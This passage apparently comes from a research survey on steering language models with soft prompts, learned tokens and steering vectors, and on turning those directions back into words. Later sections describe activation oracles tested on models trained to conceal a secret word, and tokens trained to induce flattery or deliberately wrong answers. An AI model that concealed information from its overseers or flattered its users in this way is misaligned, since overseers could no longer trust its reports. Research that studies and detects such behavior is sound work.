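| Vision-language model in place of the decoder | 16.4% | 27.3% | 31.2% |

The decoder's lead over Concept Sliders is largest under the strictest limit on how much the images may change. The margin is less certain than it looks, because Yamamoto and colleagues chose the best strength for each method on the same prompts they used for the final scores. They also have not checked the judge against human ratings.

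All eight attributes, including watercolor, rain and golden-hour lighting, have names. The method works only if the target can be stated in an answer, and the adapter can learn only what distinguishes that answer from the alternative. If a user asked the decoder about a set of example faces and it replied "thick, arched eyebrows", training toward that reply would reintroduce the ambiguity of the original prompt. Describing a language model's steering vector in words carries a similar risk.

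## Prompts and new words learned from examples

Steering vectors and sliders change the computation inside a model, but people can also leave the model as it is and fit the prompt to the examples. Gradient descent can adjust the prompt's tokens, or vectors that take the place of tokens, until the output resembles the examples. A language model can also draft and revise a prompt. Some of these methods search for the description that the user couldn't supply.

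### Soft prompts

A soft prompt puts trained vectors in place of some of the embeddings that a model looks up for the prompt's tokens:

*P*\* = arg min over *P* of the average of −log *p*(*y* | *P*, *x*),

where *P* is a list of vectors, *x* is an input and *y* is an exemplar of the desired output. Training changes only *P*. Textual inversion does much the same for an image generator with a single vector.

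A soft prompt's vectors can take any values, so they can fit the exemplars more closely than words can. But they need not lie near any real token, and nobody can read them. A soft prompt also works in only one model, because other models have different embeddings. People who can send a model only text can't use soft prompts.

Replacing each vector in a trained soft prompt with the embedding of the nearest real token usually makes the prompt much worse, because that embedding can be far from the vector.

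### PEZ

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, brought the real tokens into the training itself. Their method, PEZ, looks for a hard prompt. It keeps a list of continuous vectors *P* and repeats these steps:

1. Replace each vector in *P* with the nearest token's embedding, which gives a temporary prompt *P*′.
2. Run the model on *P*′ and calculate the gradient *g* of the loss there.
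3. Use that gradient to update the continuous vectors, *P* ← *P* − *γg*, where *γ* is the learning rate.

At the end, the program converts *P* to real tokens one last time.

Keeping the continuous vectors lets small updates add up. Suppose embeddings were single numbers, with real tokens at 0 and 1, and each update moved an embedding that started at 0 by 0.2 toward 1. A program that rounded to the nearest token after every update would return to 0 each time. PEZ keeps the unrounded values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so after the third update the nearest token is 1.

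To find a prompt for an image *x*, Wen and colleagues minimized

1 − cos(*f*(*P*′), *g*(*x*)),

where *f* and *g* are CLIP's encoders for text and images. This is much cheaper than running an image generator at every step. They then gave the finished prompt to Stable Diffusion 2, which uses the same text encoder.

Wen and colleagues also used the method to find a single prompt for several images in one style, then inserted it into phrases such as "a tiger in the style of". The resulting pictures show the style on new subjects. One of the prompts contains "illustration", "watercolor" and "stargazing", which describe a style fairly well, but also "yokohama", "internationalwomensday" and fragments such as "resonvillains". The only way to learn what "yokohama" contributes would be to remove it and look at the resulting pictures. The evidence for style is only two sets of pictures, without any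 measurement.

For single images, Wen and colleagues compared PEZ with CLIP Interrogator, a tool that writes a caption and adds phrases from a bank of about 106,000 artist names and prompt phrases. They used a larger CLIP model, not used in the search, to score how similar each prompt's generated image was to the original. On everyday photographs, PEZ scored 0.674 with eight tokens and CLIP Interrogator scored 0.690 with about 77. On celebrity portraits, PEZ scored 0.602 and CLIP Interrogator scored 0.558, probably because the bank has few words for real faces. Searching individual tokens may therefore help most where people have few ready-made phrases.

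Longer prompts always fitted the target image better during the search, but beyond about 16 tokens the generated images got no closer to the original. The problem was worse for soft prompts, which scored only 0.420 on the photographs and 0.451 on the portraits, although the two models share a text encoder. A soft prompt can apparently fit quirks of the model used to score it during training.

On text tasks, where Wen and colleagues trained and tested prompts on the same model, soft prompts were more accurate than hard ones. The table shows how often GPT-2 Large chose the correct topic for a news story from four options. Without a learned prompt, it was right 58.3 percent of the time.

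| Training examples | PEZ | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70.9% | 74.9% |
| 16 | 74.2% | 79.9% |
| Large training set | 76.9% | 92.8% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the prompt in the bottom row was ten tokens placed before the story and the prompts in the others were three tokens placed after it. Still, the soft prompt seems to gain much more from extra examples, presumably because a few real tokens can't hold as much information. The hard prompts were again partly unreadable. One for judging film reviews included "energetic screenplay" among word fragments. Their advantage is that they can be reused on other models. Prompts found on GPT-2 Large raised the accuracy of OPT-6.7B, a model about nine times as large, from 58.7 to 72.4 percent on film reviews.

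### Better searches for the wrong goal

Later methods produced more readable prompts. *Hard Prompts Made Interpretable* (Choi, Bae and colleagues, 2024) uses reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each finished prompt rather than gradients. A small language model helps choose the prompt one token at a time, and each choice is limited to the 10,000 tokens that the model rates most likely to come next. GPT-4V rated the prompts for readability on a scale from 1 to 5. On three sets of images, PEZ's prompts averaged between 1.7 and 2.1, and this method's averaged between 2.3 and 3.6. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts are often not grammatical sentences.

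A more basic problem is that a search can succeed at its stated goal and still find a poor prompt. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) tested how well PEZ, random search, GCG and AutoDAN could recover 100 known prompts from images generated with them. GCG uses the gradient to pick promising replacements for single tokens, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. AutoDAN builds the prompt one token at a time and can favor tokens that a language model assigns high probability.

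All these optimizers found prompts with higher CLIP similarity to the images than the original prompts had. Yet captions from BLIP-2, an ordinary captioning program that does no optimization for the individual image, produced pictures about as close to the originals as PEZ's or closer, depending on the measure. GCG's prompts had higher CLIP similarity than PEZ's but produced less faithful pictures. Williams and colleagues conclude that CLIP similarity is a poor proxy for a prompt's effect in the generator.

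One original prompt asked for a friendly goblin with a big nose, covered in branches and moss. PEZ found "goofy", "smiling", "scary" and "orc". GCG found "goog" and "criticalrole", the name of a web series about *Dungeons & Dragons*. That name evokes a lot of fantasy imagery in a word or two, but most people wouldn't think of using it to describe a goblin. The picture had been made from a good description, so an optimizer's failure to find one is weak evidence that a target can't be put into words.

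The best method in the comparison was PRISM, in which a vision-language model writes the prompt. The model revises the prompt using the target image, its earlier prompts, the images they produced and a judge's scores. For the goblin, it wrote "Friendly green goblin face, smiling, tangled branches, soft forest background".

By 2026, prompts written by language models were clearly ahead in both fidelity and speed. In *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2026) report that PEZ took 191 seconds per image and its pictures had a CLIP similarity of 0.725 to the targets. VGD, in which a language model writes the prompt under CLIP's guidance, took 16 seconds and scored 0.804.

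In Liu and colleagues' own method, a vision-language model describes the target's content, CLIP picks terms for medium, style, lighting and quality from a fixed list, and a language model combines the description and terms into candidate prompts. The method keeps the candidate with the highest CLIP similarity to the target. On a set of AI-generated pictures, its prompts had a similarity to the target of 0.353, compared with 0.297 for VGD. But the pictures made from the prompts alone were about as close to the targets as VGD's, at 0.807 and 0.806, which supports Williams and colleagues' warning.

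Liu and colleagues raised their score to 0.928 by also recovering the starting noise, which largely determines the layout. They argue that no prompt alone can reliably reconstruct an image. This limitation matters less when the target is a style, because a user who wants a new scene in an illustrator's style doesn't want the old layout. A reconstruction score penalizes every departure from that layout.

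### Language models that write style instructions

For text, researchers have had language models write prompts since 2022. *Towards Robust Argumentative Essay Understanding via TIDE* (2026) describes two early methods. In APE, a model proposes candidate instructions and a program keeps those that work best on the task. OPRO also shows the model how earlier candidates scored before it proposes new ones. Another early method, which *APIO* (2025) attributes to Honovich and colleagues, has the model write the instruction directly from example data, without an initial prompt.

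*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical revision loop. A program runs the current prompt on training examples and collects the wrong answers. A language model then uses the prompt and these wrong answers to write several revisions. The program keeps the revisions that do best on separate validation examples. After at most three rounds, it tests the best prompt on data not used to revise or select prompts.

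The loop depends on knowing which answers are wrong, but a paragraph in a columnist's voice has no correct answer to check against, so the model may invent its criticism. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes a procedure in which the model criticizes an output without access to the loss, turns that criticism into advice about the prompt, and then rewrites the prompt. With a style target, such criticism would probably reflect the model's general idea of good writing and move the prompt away from the author's style, so the model needs to see the exemplars when it criticizes an output.

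*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) uses a language model to infer a user's preferences from their writing and refine the description over several iterations by comparison with the samples. The true preferences are known, so the descriptions can be checked against them. In one case, the user preferred a question-and-answer structure, personification, archaic language and the style of a podcast. The first description included archaic language, vivid imagery and a narrative or script. The third included the podcast format, and the fourth added personified metaphors and "subtle questions". The fourth also included poetic conclusions, which weren't among the true preferences but may have been common in the samples.

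Edits can show the contrast between what a user wants and doesn't want more clearly than finished texts can. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), a model summarizes an article, the user revises the summary, and the model infers preferences from the changes and adds them to the next prompt. Whatever the user leaves alone is probably acceptable, much as a before-and-after pair of pictures shows what an edit should preserve. But people don't fix everything they dislike, so an unchanged sentence is weaker evidence than a changed one.

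*Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026) combines a description with exemplars. A model builds a structured profile of the author's style, with fields such as sentence length, hedging and transitional phrases. The model then writes a draft and, over several rounds, scores it against four of the author's texts and revises it. This process improves the draft but not the prompt for the next one. The model also scores its own imitation, and language models that rated one text at a time did badly in the tests of judges described earlier.

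A prompt written by a model may not describe the target. In one condition of *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, a language model wrote its own prompt for imitating an author. The prompt in the appendix tells the model that it specializes in mimicking human authors and should preserve the meaning of the original. These instructions would suit any author, so all the information about the individual comes from the accompanying samples.

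### Training a new word

Neologism learning adds a new word to the model's vocabulary instead of searching for existing ones. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed the method in a position paper, and Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested it in much more detail on Gemma-3-4B-IT.

The new token *c* gets its own embedding, which starts as a copy of the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate" or "single". Everything else in the model stays frozen, and the model can accept the token as input but can't generate it.

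Each training example consists of a request *x*, a chosen response *y*ᶜ that shows the target and a rejected response *y*ʳ that doesn't. The request is an ordinary question followed by "Give me a {neologism} answer", with the new token in the braces. The rejected response is typical of what the model says by default. Nothing in the example names the target, so the token can get its meaning only from the responses that follow it.

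Training adjusts the embedding to minimize

*L* = −log *σ*(*β*[log(*p*(*y*ᶜ|*x*)/*p*(*y*ʳ|*x*)) − log(*p*₀(*y*ᶜ|*x*)/*p*₀(*y*ʳ|*x*))]) − log *σ*(*β* log(*p*(*y*ᶜ|*x*)/*p*₀(*y*ᶜ|*x*))).

Here *p* is the probability under the model with the current embedding, *p*₀ is the probability before training, *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how sharply the loss responds. (The paper prints a plus sign where the formula above subtracts the *p*₀ ratio. This is presumably a misprint, because DPO, the method on which the loss is based, subtracts it.)

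The first term falls when the token raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. On its own, this term could reward a token that makes both responses less probable. For example, if the log probability of the chosen response drops from −50 to −60 and that of the rejected response drops from −40 to −80, the difference between them improves from −10 to 20, even though the chosen response has become less likely. The second term prevents this by penalizing the drop in the chosen response's log probability.

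As with steering vectors, it helps to show the model examples of what the target is not, which here are the rejected responses. With a simpler loss that only made the chosen responses more probable, the tokens closed an average of 70 percent of the gap between the model's default behavior and the training data, compared with 92 percent when the loss also used the rejected responses. The difference was largest for frequent use of the word "like", where the tokens closed 30 percent of the gap instead of 103 percent.

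### Control over simple targets

The seven targets were long answers, short answers, single sentences, frequent use of "like", flattery, refusals and wrong answers. A strong model wrote the chosen responses by following plain instructions. Hewitt and colleagues trained each token on 2,100 examples from 700 questions and tested it on 100 other questions.

Six of the tokens closed between 95 and 105 percent of the gap. The exception was the token for long answers, which closed 36 percent. It raised the average length from the model's default of 778 words to about 1,040, while the training answers averaged about 1,500.

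Hewitt and colleagues also tried five concepts from AxBench, including references to islands and to payments. This time the training responses came from Gemma itself, prompted with a written description of the concept. Those responses scored between 1.72 and 1.92 out of 2, and the tokens' overall scores ranged from 1.54 to 1.91. The tokens did about as well as the description on four concepts and worse on payments. These results show that examples can replace a description, but not that they can outperform one.

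A new word should work after more than one fixed phrase, so Hewitt and colleagues tested five of the tokens in other sentences. The table shows the share of the gap that the tokens closed. For requests with "not", a higher score means that less of the target appeared.

| Request | Trained on one phrase | Trained on many phrases |
|---|---|---|
| The original phrase | 101% | 94% |
| One token in various phrases | 75% | 96% |
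| One token with "not" | 76% | 89% |
| Two tokens together | 52% | 76% |

The varied training included ten ways of asking for the target and six ways of asking for its absence, with the chosen and rejected responses swapped for those six. This training also ran for about ten times as many steps, so some of the improvement could come from longer training. The results support the idea that a new word can combine with ordinary language, but much of this ability has to be trained.

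The embeddings also tended to grow unusually long, which might disturb the model in other contexts. Penalizing lengths above 1 raised the average score across all kinds of request from 86 to 89 percent, but lowered the score for two tokens together from 76 to 54 percent, so it isn't a clear improvement for someone who wants to combine targets.

*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared new words with LoRA adapters and found that the new words did better when both were trained on the same data with the same settings. The model also keeps its default behavior available whenever the prompt doesn't contain the new word. But identical settings don't necessarily make the comparison fair, since a learning rate that suits one embedding may work poorly for a LoRA adapter. Tuning each method separately would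 be a better test.

### A target nobody had described

All of these targets have plain descriptions. The experiment mentioned earlier, on answers that are more probable under a stronger model (Gemini), comes closer to a target that people can show but not describe. To count as "likely", an answer needed an average log probability per byte at least 0.03 higher, which makes each byte about 3 percent more probable.

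Hewitt and colleagues found exemplars by sampling many answers from Gemini and keeping those that passed this test. A person reading these exemplars would struggle to say what they have in common. The researchers also collected exemplars of "short" answers and of "numerical" answers, which contain more digits, and trained the three new words together. If an answer met more than one criterion, they also used it as a training example for requests that combined the corresponding words. For comparison, they showed the same Gemma model five exemplars in the prompt.

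In the table, a combination's score is the harmonic mean of the success rates for its parts, so failing at one part lowers the score sharply. The last two columns show how many answers were likely, whether or not the request asked for likely answers.

| Request | Few-shot: score | New words: score | Few-shot: likely | New words: likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 92.2% | 73.6% | 52.3% | 72.2% |
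| Numerical | 97.7% | 96.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |
| Likely | 28.1% | 66.7% | 28.1% | 66.7% |
| Short, numerical | 57.0% | 54.8% | 21.7% | 55.1% |
| Short, likely | 69.9% | 69.7% | 60.5% | 74.0% |
| Numerical, likely | 19.5% | 37.0% | 10.9% | 24.4% |
| All three | 38.7% | 48.2% | 24.2% | 67.2% |

The new word succeeded more than twice as often as the exemplars in the prompt for "likely", but the exemplars did clearly better for "short", presumably because even a small model can detect that five answers are brief. These results roughly fit the idea that training helps most when the common quality is hard to detect.

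But the table also suggests that "likely" was easier to describe than it seems. Answers requested with the new word for "short" scored higher on likelihood (72.2 percent) than answers requested with the new word for "likely" (66.7 percent). With exemplars in the prompt, showing short answers worked almost twice as well as showing likely ones. Someone who guessed that brevity mattered and wrote "keep it short" might therefore have come close to the trained word's results, but Hewitt and colleagues didn't report testing a written instruction.

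They argue that the token means more than "short". When they asked for an answer that was both numerical and likely, 4 percent of the answers were short and 24.4 percent were likely, compared with 10.9 percent for few-shot prompting. The new words therefore capture something about likelihood apart from brevity. But the new words worked much less often in this case, so brevity probably explains a large part of the 67 percent.

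### Five demonstrations against a training set

The two methods also used very different amounts of data. The prompt contained five examples. The paper lists 176 training examples for "likely" alone and 427 for combinations that include it, though some may be counted more than once. "Likely" was so hard to learn that Hewitt and colleagues gave the examples for it alone ten times the usual weight. The comparison shows what a user with hundreds of examples can gain from training, but not which method would work better if both had the same five.

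In the earlier comparison of Gemma with Gemini models, the prompt introduced a made-up word and illustrated it with ten questions, each with an accepted and a rejected answer. The table shows the share of the gap closed, with the trained token for comparison:

| Target | Gemma, trained token | Gemma, ten examples | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ten examples | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
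| Single sentence | 98% | 71% | 82% | 90% |
| Use of "like" | 103% | 13% | 140% | 83% |
| Flattery | 103% | 30% | 109% | 107% |
| Refusal | 95% | 67% | 110% | 109% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 49% | 41% | 40% |
| Average | 101% | 46% | 96% | 86% |

Ten examples were enough for the Gemini models on every target except wrong answers. The models may have inferred that target from the examples too, but avoided giving false information. Flash's 140 percent for "like" also raises its average, even though overshooting the examples would be an error if the goal were to match their style.

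These models are from 2025, and newer ones might need no training for targets like these. The same test for "likely" would be more informative, because the other five targets are easy to name once someone has noticed them, but nobody has reported it.

Adding more demonstrations to the prompt may not close the gap either. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that imitation of an author stopped improving after five excerpts, in tests with up to 20. The researchers suspect that the extra excerpts either added little new information or made the prompt too long for the model to handle. Wang and colleagues found a similar result with two to ten exemplars. Gradient training doesn't have to fit every example into one prompt, so it can keep improving results as the collection grows, as it did for the soft prompts on news topics.

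With very few examples, however, training has less of an advantage. Choi and colleagues compared methods on seven text classification tasks with small training sets. Average accuracy was 77.3 percent with demonstrations in the prompt, 75.4 percent with soft prompts, and 82.8 percent with their own hard prompts. Classification isn't style, but the result gives someone with three sample emails a reason to start with few-shot prompting. Someone with several hundred paragraphs by a columnist has enough material to try training a new word. For each paragraph, they would also need a request it could answer and the model's default answer to that request, much as StyleVector does.

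### A prompt or a form of steering

A trained token appears in a prompt among ordinary words, and the model processes it in the usual way. Hewitt and colleagues consider this an advantage over steering vectors, which require changes to the model's computation during generation.

But the same token can also be written as a steering intervention. If its embedding starts as *e*₀, the embedding of "accurate", and ends as *e*, then

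*e* = *e*₀ + *v*.

Training produces a vector *v* that is added to the input at only one position. Later tokens can pick up the trained token's effect through attention, as they do with any word in the prompt. An ordinary steering vector usually acts at a later layer and on every token the model generates.

Recent work on steering blurs the boundary further. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that steering only a few tokens, sometimes just one, often keeps much of the control of steering throughout generation and does less harm to the model's general abilities. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a written prompt as a kind of activation steering that changes each token's activations by a different amount, whereas most steering methods use the same coefficient for every token.

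A trained token, unlike a written prompt, may have an effect that no sequence of words can produce. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), researchers trained new embeddings on Qwen and Gemma models, starting from the embedding of "thing". The trained embeddings ended far from "thing", which was still the nearest word in the vocabulary. That distance doesn't prove that the tokens mean something new, and they had less effect than an ordinary English label. Before any fine-tuning, a label for recklessness, the trait in question, raised the odds of a reckless answer over its matched alternative by a factor of at least 55. The trained token raised them by a factor of about two to five on Qwen and not at all on Gemma. These tokens were meant to protect models during fine-tuning, not to steer them, so their weak effect is little evidence about Hewitt and colleagues' method.

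Other trained tokens get their meaning from written definitions or instructions. *Concept Tokens* (2026) describes a method that also trains one embedding in a frozen model, but on definitions of a concept instead of exemplars. Gist tokens compress a long instruction into a few vectors. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) reports that its tokens for single behaviors are as effective as written instructions. These tokens can save prompt space or be easier to combine, but a user who has only exemplars must first write the definition or instruction.

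A user can choose a trained token to combine the target with words such as "not" or "and", or a steering vector to adjust the target's strength with a coefficient. It might also be possible to adjust a token's strength by scaling *v* or by asking for a "slightly" {neologism} answer, but Hewitt and colleagues report no test of either.

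## Translating a direction back into words

People can control a model with a steering vector or a trained word without knowing exactly what that vector or word does. One way to find out is to get a verbalization, a natural-language description of its effect. The description might show that a vector meant to capture a columnist's voice also captures her politics. If the description works as a prompt, the target can be put into words after all, and the user may not need the vector.

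### Plug-in evaluation

To test a verbalization, Hewitt and colleagues put it into the prompt in place of the trained word and measure how much of the effect remains. They call this plug-in evaluation. For any direction or trained word, the result is a ratio:

recovery = (score with description − baseline) / (score with direction − baseline),

where the baseline is the model's score without either. Suppose a steering vector raises the share of ironic sentences from 10 to 50 percent, and a description of the vector raises it to 40 percent. The recovery is then 0.75. A value near 1 means that the description has about as much effect on the score as the direction does.

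The percentages given earlier for the seven simple targets are relative to the gap between the model's default and the training answers. The table instead compares each description's raw score with that of the trained word it describes. Flattery, refusals and wrong answers are rated from 1 to 10.

| Target | Baseline | Trained word | Description | Recovery | Best synonym and its recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
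| Long answers (words) | 778 | 1,046 | 1,061 | 1.05 | "voluminous", 0.65 |
| Short answers (words) | 787 | 54 | 23 | 1.04 | "identical", 0.55 |
| Single sentence (sentences) | 42.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.00 | "statement", 0.88 |
| Use of "like" (share of words) | 0.3% | 9.3% | 3.1% | 0.31 | "single", 0.04 |
| Flattery | 1.6 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 0.97 | "unparalleled", 0.32 |
| Refusals | 1.3 | 8.7 | 7.2 | 0.80 | "nonfunctional", 0.46 |
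| Wrong answers | 1.3 | 7.8 | 9.3 | 1.23 | "tiny", 0.23 |

The choice of denominator matters most for long answers. The description closed only 39 percent of the gap to the training answers, but the trained word itself closed only 36 percent, so the description conveyed the word's whole effect on length. A description can therefore be excellent even when the direction it describes is poor. The ratio is also unreliable for a direction that has almost no effect, because its denominator is then close to zero.

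Researchers could recover most of the seven targets from words that Gemma had learned only through examples. It is less surprising that descriptions of the targets exist, since all seven began as plain instructions.

### Asking a model what its new word means

Hewitt and colleagues asked the model that had the new word to describe it, a technique they call self-verbalization. They asked Gemma for synonyms and wrote the first few words of its reply so that it would start listing them immediately. In a longer questionnaire, they also asked what answers that fit the word are like, what tone they have and what instruction would produce them. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared these replies with Gemma's replies to similar questions without the word, and condensed the first set into one prompt.

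The answers can be useful even when they are partly nonsense. When asked for ten synonyms of the word trained to mean single-sentence answers, Gemma called it Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "no", "absence", "void" and "lack", among others. As described earlier, "lack" sharply shortened Gemma's answers. When asked for "a lack answer", Gemma gave a tiramisu recipe that consisted of little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word "lack" also sharply shortened answers from Gemini, which had never processed the trained word.

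Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that seems unrelated to the target but has a similar effect on models. Not every odd word has this effect. Asking for "a record answer" left Gemma's average almost unchanged, at 42.8 sentences. But nobody asked people for "a lack answer", and some might also guess that most of the answer should be missing. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so testing another company's models would better show how widely the synonym works.

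Many of the other synonyms may reflect the word each embedding started from rather than what it learned in training. The embedding for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The embeddings for flattery, "like" and wrong answers started as copies of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for them included "unique", "solitary" and "small". The starting word can also affect responses by itself, since asking for "an accurate answer" shortened them from 787 words to 597. Training the same word from several unrelated starting points and keeping only the synonyms that appear every time would reduce this problem.

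### Low and high recovery can both mislead

The description for frequent use of "like" had a low recovery, even though a plain instruction had produced the training answers. The description first asked for a "solitary, introspective, and slightly awkward tone" and short sentences about isolated thoughts, and only later mentioned fillers such as "like". The other instructions probably weakened the correct one. A low recovery may therefore just mean that the description was poor.

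Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini identified the fillers because Gemma's replies to the questionnaire were full of them, not because the replies mentioned them. This suggests that a strong model could also describe a style by comparing steered and unsteered text and listing the differences, without a self-description from the steered model.

The description of the word for wrong answers has the opposite problem. It recovered 123 percent of the word's effect (127 percent of the gap to the training answers), but it is an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters and to avoid complete sentences. The original instruction was to give factually wrong or fatally flawed answers. A judge that rates only wrongness gives high scores to both kinds of answer, such as a false date and the word "purple", though a reader could easily tell them apart.

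The error probably comes from the questionnaire. Each question ended with a request for an answer of the trained kind, so Gemma may have answered the questions wrongly too. When asked what instruction would cause its behavior, it proposed picking a random word from a list that included "banana" and "bicycle". Gemini then put the random words into the description.

High recovery therefore shows only that the description and the direction get similar scores on one measure. For a columnist's voice, that measure might be a style embedding, which has the weaknesses described earlier. A stricter test would also compare the two sets of outputs on length, fluency and copied wording, and include readers' judgments of which set is closer to reserved exemplars.

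Matching a steered model's behavior is also easier than matching its activations, so a prompt may produce the same kind of text even if no prompt can reproduce the activations exactly.

### Asking a model about an injected direction

A steering vector can't appear in a question as a trained word can, but researchers can add it to a model's activations and ask whether the model notices anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes such experiments on Gemma-3-27B with vectors for 500 concepts, such as "bread" and "justice". The researchers told the model that they might have injected a thought, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

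With the standard prompt, the model never reported detecting a thought when there was none. For 242 of the 500 concepts, it detected the injection in at least 32 percent of trials. But when the prompt didn't mention injections, or described them as "strong associations", the model made more false reports and detected fewer real injections.

Models can apparently report more than they do by default. At a lower steering strength, Gemma detected the injection in 10.8 percent of trials, and both detected it and named the concept in 4.6 percent. Removing a direction associated with refusals raised these figures to 63.8 and 24.1 percent, but false claims rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. The researchers think that training a model to deny having thoughts discourages it from reporting injected ones.

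Correctly naming an added direction is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems, because adding a direction for "bread" at a late layer makes the model more likely to produce the word "bread", whatever the question. The researchers therefore concentrate on detection, which requires the model to recognize that something in its activations doesn't fit the context.

This shortcut wouldn't help with a columnist's voice, because no single word names it. Across 500 concepts, all of which had names, the direction that separated detected from undetected concepts also correlated at 0.605 with how easily a concept can be put into words. Models may therefore be least able to report the targets that users most need them to report. If a model failed to notice a style vector, that would not show that the vector had no effect, since the model might deny noticing anything while writing in the columnist's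 style.

### Splitting a steering vector into SAE features

A steering vector has the same number of dimensions as an activation, so one can run it through a sparse autoencoder and read the labels of the most active features. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) gives two reasons why the result is misleading. The paper mainly studies a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B.

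One problem is that the encoder is meant for ordinary activations. A steering vector *x* is usually so short that the constant *b* contributes much more than *Wx* to the encoder's output, ReLU(*Wx* + *b*). Mayne and colleagues showed this by encoding a vector of zeros. Four of the five most active features were the same as for the corrigibility vector. The leading feature had a value of 95.04 for the corrigibility vector and 89.06 for the zeros, so only about 6 of the 95 came from the corrigibility vector.

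Making the vector longer doesn't solve the problem. Ordinary activations share a large component whatever the text, and *b* compensates for it. Subtracting the negative examples from the positive ones removes this component from a steering vector, and lengthening the vector can't restore it.

The other problem is that the encoder's ReLU turns negative values into zero. A steering vector points away from its negative examples as well as toward its positive ones, so many of its features should have negative values. Of the features active on the corrigibility examples, 51.2 percent were more active on the negative ones, and the encoder makes these features look irrelevant.

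The encoder's output can also include a feature that has nothing to do with either set of examples. Mayne and colleagues found a feature that was strongly active on the negative examples but not on the positive ones. A second feature pointed in nearly the opposite direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.82, and was rarely active on either set. The steering vector pointed away from the first feature and therefore toward the second, so the encoder's output showed the second as active. In the same way, a vector that makes prose less formal could appear to add an unrelated quality.

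Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the positive and negative activations separately and then subtracting the feature values. The encoder then receives only ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative. They left testing this to future work, but the feature rankings described earlier use the same order of steps. Subtracting after encoding brings in reconstruction errors from both encodings. A feature's label may also still be wrong, as it was for Qwen's "AI self-disclaimer" feature.

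### Activation oracles

A feature dictionary gives a list of labels, but a user might prefer to ask a direct question, such as whether a vector contains sarcasm. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In the method of Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, the oracle is a copy of the model it examines, with its own LoRA adapter. Its prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation, followed by the question. At an early layer, the program changes the oracle's own activation *h* at each placeholder to

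*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v* / ‖*v*‖,

where *v* is the activation or direction to examine. The scaling makes the addition as long as *h*, so the oracle can handle vectors of very different lengths.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. In one task, the oracle answered questions about a model's hidden instructions, such as what tone to use. In another, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text. In a third, it predicted the words before or after the ones that produced the activations. This third task needs no labels, so any text can serve as training data.

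One test of the oracles used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracles named the word in 21 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. They did at least as well as such methods on all four of the paper's tasks. On three of the tasks, they also matched or beat the best method of any kind, including methods that only prompt the model.

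One of these tasks is close to reading a steering vector. Karvonen and colleagues ran the same prompt through a model before and after fine-tuning, subtracted the earlier activations from the later ones, and gave the oracle the difference. From an innocuous prompt, the oracle could tell that one model had been trained on risky financial advice. That topic has a familiar name, though. An oracle trained on answers such as "Formal and professional" might describe a columnist's voice as "witty and conversational", which would be true but would also fit many other writers.

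How confident an oracle sounds doesn't show whether its answer is right. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles on secret words, and the oracles were right in 17 to 65 percent of cases. Asking them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful information. One oracle gave 100 percent for both a correct answer and an incorrect one, and on average it gave higher scores when it was wrong.

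Asking the same question 20 times and using the share of answers that agree works better. In the same pair of examples, 75 percent of the samples agreed on the correct answer and 10 percent on the incorrect one. When Torrielli and colleagues had the oracles choose from a list of the 20 possible words, accuracy rose on every oracle and more than doubled on one, and the confidence estimates became more useful. A user who has no name for the target has no such list. They can still sample repeatedly, but someone has to decide whether "wry" and "dryly funny" count as the same answer.

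An oracle may also be unable to use the most specific words. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained some oracles on the ordinary version of Qwen3-8B and others on versions hiding a secret word. An oracle trained on a version hiding "leaf" became worse at finding "leaf", though they had expected it might become especially good at it. In the clearest setting, oracles named the hidden word 94 percent of the time when trained on the ordinary model, 71 percent when trained on a model with a different secret, and 35 percent when trained on a model with the same secret.

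A simple classifier could still detect the hidden word from the oracle's own activations, although the oracle's answers didn't include it. Perhaps the oracle had learned to ignore something that was present in all of its training data and never helped it answer a question. Whatever the cause, an oracle's failure to describe a target doesn't show that the activations lack it. Someone who has fine-tuned a model on a columnist's work should also be wary of training an oracle on that same model, because the oracle might learn to ignore the columnist's style.

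### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles learn from questions that somebody has chosen. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, test explanations in a more general way. One model, the verbalizer, reads an activation and writes a text about it. Another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction. This resembles plug-in evaluation, except that the explanation has to reproduce an activation instead of a behavior.

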